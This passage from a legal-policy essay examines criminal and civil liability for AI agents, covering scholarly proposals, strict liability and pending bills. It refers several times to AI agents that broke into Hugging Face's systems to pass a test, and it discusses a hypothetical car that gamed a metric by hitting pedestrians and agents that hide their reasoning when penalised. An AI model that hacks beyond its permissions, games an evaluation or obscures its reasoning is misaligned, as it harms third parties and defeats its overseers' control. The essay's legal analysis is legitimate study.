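In June 2026, an executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues think this may expose companies to liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may well change which cases prosecutors bring, but it can't remove the requirement to prove intentional access. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what agents do, especially for computer crimes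 that no human intended (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

### Objective standards for risky agents

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would not look for a guilty mind in an AI program. They compare the program to an agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, that has no intentions but creates risks. When a person's thoughts cannot be discovered, the law sometimes presumes that they intended the consequences of their actions, and sometimes compares their conduct with a reasonable person's. Ayres and Balkin would do both with AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposefully, courts would hold the program's designers and users to a standard of reasonableness.

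Ayres and Balkin base their case on why the law considers a defendant's state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A lower standard would make people afraid to speak. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it this protection. They also think nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

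The objection is that liability falls on the program's developers, who, unlike the program, have liberty to protect. This matters fairly little for damages, since companies already pay for unreasonable conduct, but a great deal for prison sentences. If a developer's unreasonable conduct could stand in for the purpose that a crime requires, an engineer could go to prison for an aim that no human had. English judges tried something similar for murder in 1960, and Parliament reversed the rule seven years later. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal in detail only to defamation and copyright, where it is much easier to accept.

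A December 2023 bill in Congress, which Ayres and Balkin mention in a footnote, would drop the state-of-mind requirement for breaches of securities law involving AI, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The victim would not have to prove carelessness.

The claim that AI agents have no intentions is also less secure than it was in 2024. The July agents planned how to get into Hugging Face and adjusted their plans when an attempt failed, which is most of what Bratman means by intending something. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Such a test could establish that the access was intentional under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the court would still need a rule for deciding whose access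 it was.

### Punishing the AI

Another response is to make the AI a defendant. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models of criminal liability, one of which holds the AI itself directly liable. Hallevy argues that if an AI meets every element of an offence, nothing should prevent its conviction, just as nothing prevents a corporation's.

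Abbott and Sarch take the idea that an AI could have purposes and knowledge more seriously than most lawyers would. Following Bratman, they would say an AI had the purpose of causing a result if it adjusted its behaviour to bring that result about. They would say it knew a fact if it had enough of the right dispositions, such as answering yes when asked whether the fact was practically certain and changing its plans on learning that it was not.

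They test this on a self-driving car that tries to reduce the shadows on a street, because fewer shadows correlate with higher scores for reliable driving, and hits the pedestrians casting them. They suspect a court would plausibly say the car hit people intentionally, as a means of removing the shadows. This is the problem of closeness again. Their answer seems right, for the same reason that the cavers could not claim they only foresaw the fat man's death.

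For culpability in general, Abbott and Sarch use an idea close to Alexander's. An AI would be culpable if it could take account of people's interests and legal requirements but acted in a way inconsistent with giving them proper weight. An AI built without any capacity to consider people would therefore not be culpable, even though it would be more dangerous. A developer could avoid having its product convicted by leaving out that capacity, which might have prevented the harm.

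Punishing today's AI systems might deter the people who own them, even though it would not frighten the systems themselves. If a court could order the destruction of a valuable model, its developer would have a reason to prevent serious harm. A conviction might also give victims some public recognition of the harm. Abbott and Sarch doubt that these benefits are enough. Giving AI even a limited legal personality would require major changes to criminal law, and an entity with legal duties may gradually acquire legal rights. Putting the AI on trial could also protect the company, since people in the experiments blamed owners less as they blamed the AI more.

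A legal person also needs a human behind it whom a court can reach. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An AI agent acts without such officeholders, so making it a legal person would not by itself give a victim anyone to pursue.

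Abbott and Sarch reject punishing AI and prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with broader civil liability. An "AI Abuse Act" could make it a crime to use AI maliciously or recklessly, or to fail to design, test and monitor it responsibly. For Hard AI Crimes, they consider naming a Responsible Person in advance. This would be the manufacturer or supplier if the AI is a commercial product, and otherwise the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. The Responsible Person would be guilty of negligence for failing to supervise the AI as the statute required. A bolder version would impose strict liability, which they find easier to defend if the penalty is only a fine. They rule out a general crime of building systems that might foreseeably do some serious harm, because most of the early developers of the internet would have been guilty of it.

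### Treating the agent's conduct as the company's

A corporation has no mind, so courts usually treat its employees' mental states as its own. This approach fails when software does the work. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, described the problem in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019). If a trader uses inside information, his employer may be liable because of what he knew. If a trading algorithm does the same, no employee has that knowledge, and the algorithm is not an employee. Diamantis thinks this gives companies a reason to automate before they have tested their systems properly, since replacing a person with software removes a source of liability.

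Diamantis proposes that when a company uses an algorithm in an employee's role, the company should be treated as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way. The company could then have a purpose or knowledge that none of its staff had, without anyone needing to believe that the algorithm itself has a mind. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) develops this proposal into a detailed doctrine.

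Civil courts have already held companies liable for what their AI systems say in simple cases. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a dispute over a discount that Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and lost. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI summaries of search results, and rejected the defence that users know to check the summaries. Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise a company could save money and avoid responsibility by replacing its writers, lawyers or doctors with AI.

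The July break-in is a harder case for this approach. A chatbot that quotes a fare is doing a job for the airline, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test and attacked to pass it. An employer is normally liable for an employee's crime only if he was doing his job and acting at least partly in the company's interest. If a human employee broke into another firm to cheat on a training exercise, a court might well decide that he had acted for himself. Treating the agents like employees would then clear OpenAI too. Holding the company responsible anyway would need a different justification, such as its choice to create the risk.

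### Strict liability and payment in advance

The law holds people who use dynamite or keep tigers strictly liable for the harm that results, even if they were careful, because these activities are uncommon and remain dangerous when done well. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for treating the development of frontier AI in much the same way. The families in the Harvard case could then recover damages without proving that anyone should have done anything differently.

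Strict liability works only if the defendant can pay. Most of the expected harm from advanced AI comes from disasters so large that no one could compensate the victims, or no one would be left to sue. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes making defendants pay for the risk of these disasters before they happen, through punitive damages in smaller cases where the victims can still collect.

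As an invented example, suppose that each year a developer's agents have a 1% chance of causing an incident that costs $100 million, and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss from the catastrophe is only $50 million a year, because it can't lose more than it has. Ordinary liability therefore leaves out $950 million a year of expected harm. To make up the difference, a court would have to add $95 billion in punitive damages for every $100 million incident.

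Such an award would meet strong resistance in the United States. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and these would be 950 times as large. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, but Weil's would have to apply even to defendants who were neither, because they are meant to put a price on risk. Changing much of this would require legislation.

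The incentives could also go wrong. In the example, the developer could save about $951 million a year by preventing the small incidents, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that companies might get rid of the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe. Weil would therefore set damages according to how closely the risk of the small incident and the risk of catastrophe move together. An agent that escapes its test and does minor damage would cost its developer far more than a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because preventing escapes also reduces the larger danger. This is a good principle, but a court would need to estimate how closely the two risks are related, which nobody has measured.

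Scholars also disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. It does this without requiring proof of anyone's state of mind. However, a regulator can stop a release before it causes harm, while a court usually acts afterward.

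### What the laws and bills require

Legislators have disagreed both about which state of mind to require and about whose it should be.

| Measure | Status | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | For one kind of harm, whether the AI's conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a human |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | For one kind of risk, whether the AI's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human |
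| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, then amended; takes effect in January 2027 | First followed SB 1047, then SB 53 |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | None; removes a defence |
| Illinois SB 3444 | In committee at the end of March 2026 | The developer's intent or recklessness |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Introduced in September 2025 | The developer's lack of reasonable care |
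| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Introduced in autumn 2026 | The operator's knowledge; what the developer knew or should have known |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | None |

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely partly on comparison with human crimes to define the disasters that developers must guard against. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea when it warns of agents doing things that would be illegal if a human did them. This comparison lets a legislature describe dangerous conduct without deciding whether an AI can have a guilty mind.

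Most crimes include a state of mind, so a law that compares an AI's conduct to a human crime requires someone to decide what the imaginary human was thinking. Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant with no meaningful supervision releases a gas to save money and kills 60 people. A human who knew the gas would kill them would be guilty of murder, but one who carelessly never thought of it would be guilty of manslaughter at most. SB 1047 would have covered both cases because it included crimes of gross negligence. SB 53 lists murder but not manslaughter, so it may leave out a disaster that an AI causes by overlooking people. SB 53 separately covers cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, without comparing them to human crimes.

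SB 53 and the RAISE Act have limited practical effect on liability because they mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and do not make anyone pay victims. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out Air Canada's argument. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so the act would not help the families in the Harvard case if they had to prove negligence.

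According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026) reports that these harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of more than $1 billion. OpenAI backed the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill on safety plans, incident reports and harm to children.

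Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when companies do highly dangerous things. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

The critics are right that the shield would leave little liability. To defeat it, victims would have to show that the developer was reckless about the critical harm itself. If the July agents had gone on to cause a catastrophe, the warning signs at OpenAI might have supported a negligence claim, but they would not have defeated the shield unless someone had been aware of a substantial risk of mass death or enormous damage.

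The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would class AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a statement from his office, Hawley compares them to a defective toy car whose maker the parents of an injured child can sue. Product liability often requires no fault, but at least one of the bill's grounds of liability is a negligence standard. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes that ground as "failure to exercise reasonable care".

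**A new hacking offence.** Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy responded to the 2026 break-ins with a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. According to 葉, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

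The bill's provisions on developers would close the gap that *Morris* leaves open. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so it plainly knew that they might be able to, and the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI in which Hawley called the company's conduct "reckless". Under the bill, prosecutors would not have to prove recklessness. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which is a severe penalty for what may be only negligence.

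The part about the operator is harder to apply. Read literally, it requires the operator to have knowledge and the agent to be reckless, so a court would have to decide whether an AI had consciously disregarded a risk. A drafter could avoid that question by requiring the operator to know that the agent was likely to do damage.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). People harmed by a side effect are usually third parties. Hugging Face, for example, had not bought or used the agents that attacked it, so it had no contract to base a claim on.

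The new EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account its ability to keep learning after sale. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, the court can presume either. A manufacturer can usually still avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a manufacturer that chose not to look cannot rely on its own ignorance.

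Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, which compensates only human beings, and only for death, injury and damage to personal property or data. The directive also applies only to products that someone has put on the market or into service, and most of the July agents ran on an unreleased research model. It might therefore not cover a disaster during a developer's own tests, even if it would cover the same model after release.

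### What each standard rewards

A liability rule also affects what developers try to find out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new agent has a dangerous fault, and that a faulty agent would have a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A test that is certain to find the fault costs $1 million, and fixing the fault costs $20 million. Testing, and repairing the agent if necessary, would therefore cost the developer $2 million on average and prevent an average of $5 million of harm.

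| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only if reckless | $0 | $2 million | Don't test |
| Liable if negligent | $5 million | $2 million | Test |
| Strictly liable | $5 million | $2 million | Test |
| Strictly liable, but able to pay only $300 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | Don't test |

The first row assumes that a court would not call a 0.5% chance of harm substantial. If the developer tests and finds the fault, it becomes aware of a 10% chance of harm and must pay for the repair or be reckless. If it never tests, it owes nothing. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not change this, because it requires a belief that a fault is highly probable, and this developer thinks one is unlikely. A recklessness standard still gives some protection against a developer that already has good reason to worry, but it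 gives other developers an incentive not to test.

SB 3444 partly offsets this by requiring a published safety protocol. A developer that has publicly described how its model might cause a mass disaster will find it harder to claim later that it was unaware of the possibility. It could still say it thought the risk was small.

The negligence row holds only if the victims can prove the developer should have tested. This may be difficult if only the developer knows which tests exist and what they would have found. Strict liability avoids that dispute, so it is the more reliable incentive for a developer that can pay. It also makes a developer pay for harm that no test would have revealed, which is hard to justify as blame but easier to justify as a cost of doing business.

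Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a safeguard before they make it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved it. They say a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness, and it can, because a careful memo may show that the company had good reasons for taking the risk. But the memo also proves that the company knew about the risk, and it may be the prosecution's best evidence if it lists a precaution that nobody took.

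Honest estimates of risk could be especially damaging in front of a jury, because many people call an injury intentional even when the employer thought it unlikely. A company lawyer who knew this might prefer a memo with no figures, although engineers need the figures to decide what to do. Negligence and strict liability weaken the incentive to leave figures out, since ignorance is no defence under either. But some incentive remains, because evidence of a known risk can still increase the damages.

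A rule that depended on the agent's state of mind would create a similar problem inside the model. If a company could be held to have acted knowingly because its agent had written "arguably unauthorized", it would have a reason to train its agents not to write such things. Google's accident with a penalty on written reasoning suggests that this training would remove such sentences faster than it would stop the conduct. Courts could avoid this by judging what the agent did and what information it had, or by giving companies credit for keeping their agents' reasoning readable.

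The last row of the table shows the weakness of strict liability for catastrophes. The developer can lose only what it owns, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing more. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk in which Weil proposed compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would want to see the tests and would charge more to a developer that refused to run them. In the example, insurance for the full $1 billion would make testing the cheaper choice again. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, and no policy would pay out after human extinction.

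Rules that apply before harm occurs do not depend on whether anyone can pay for it. LaCasse reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. Outside assessment would also weaken developers' incentive to avoid looking for risks. Once an assessor has told a developer in writing that its agent breaks into other companies' systems when it gets stuck, the developer can no longer say it was unaware of the risk.
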